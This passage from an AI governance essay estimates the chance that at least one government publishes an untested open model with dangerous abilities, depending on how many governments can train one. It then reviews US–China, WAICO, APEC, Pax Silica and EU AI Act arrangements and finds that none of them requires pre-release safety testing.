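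If private developers stopped releasing open models, a licensing government would benefit at first, because the next source of open models would be the public projects, which are about two years behind. Whether the delay lasted would then depend on governments, including whether any of them published a dangerous model without testing it first.

### The odds that somebody publishes

Suppose that n governments each fund a model with some dangerous ability, and that each has a probability p of publishing it without a safety test over the next two years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

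1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each government independently has a 10% chance of releasing the model (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one does is 27% with three governments and 65% with ten. To keep the overall chance below 10% with ten governments, each one's chance would have to be about 1%. If nine governments withheld the model but the tenth decided that the danger was exaggerated, the model would still become public.

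Real decisions wouldn't be independent, though. OpenEuroLLM has partners in many countries but makes one release, so its partners' governments count once. Governments also read the same news. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI-assisted attack so alarming that every government refuses to publish, and that without it each publishes with probability 0.2. The average for each government is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one of ten publishes falls to

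0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

Rivalry, by contrast, can raise p as more governments join in, because a government that expects a competitor to publish soon has less reason to hold back. A formula with a fixed p omits this effect.

The number of governments that could publish a model above the licensing threshold matters more than any of these refinements, and it depends on where the threshold is set. Many could do so at 10²³ FLOP, but hardly any could at 10²⁶. JUPITER would need four and a half to eight months of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on its efficiency, and no project gets the whole machine. At that threshold n is perhaps one, the EU, and only if it changed how it allocates computing time.

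The number of governments won't stay at one as training methods improve. If it rose to three and then ten while p stayed at 0.1, the risk would rise from 10% to 27% and then 65%, even if no government became more reckless. An agreement would be easiest to reach while the number is small.

### What governments have agreed

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Reuters reported that China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for incidents is useful once something has gone wrong, but the dialogue doesn't commit either government to withhold a model. Neither country controls Europe's public projects.

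The World AI Cooperation Organization is larger. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Its work so far suggests it will spread models rather than restrict them. Ferrari says it is one of the channels China uses to promote its open models directly to other governments. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it, and notes that a Chinese standards body has started drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. Those rules could matter if members adopted them, but Europe's public projects would have no obvious duty to follow them.

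The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes the United States and China but not the EU, also held its first meeting on digital policy and AI on 23 July, as Meyers and his co-authors mention. APEC's commitments are non-binding, so no statement from it could stop a release.

The American government has its own bloc, Pax Silica, which it expanded in June while the industry was still dealing with the controls on Anthropic. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the bloc aims to build a shared supply chain for AI and chips and to rely less on Chinese technology. A member could meet both aims and still publish a dangerous model.

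None of these arrangements, as described, requires a government to test a model it has funded before publishing it. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because its systemic-risk duties bind public bodies in 27 countries. But a model released on another continent could still reach Europeans, and the Act was written for the EU's market, not as a commitment to other governments.

The talks about access could lead to a wider agreement. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer assured access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. A government that funds open models could commit to testing them before release and sharing the results. Virkkunen has said that countries should agree with their partners on any measures against AI security risks, which gives American officials at least an opening to propose such an agreement.

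The memo also explains why such a bargain would be hard to strike. Other countries don't regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and the controls that appeared overnight in June probably added to that distrust. Many governments also worry more about dependence and jobs than about cyberattacks or engineered viruses, so they would see a safety commitment as a concession made in exchange for access. Stanford FSI thinks a serious cross-border incident might change their minds, but by then the model responsible might already be on thousands of computers.
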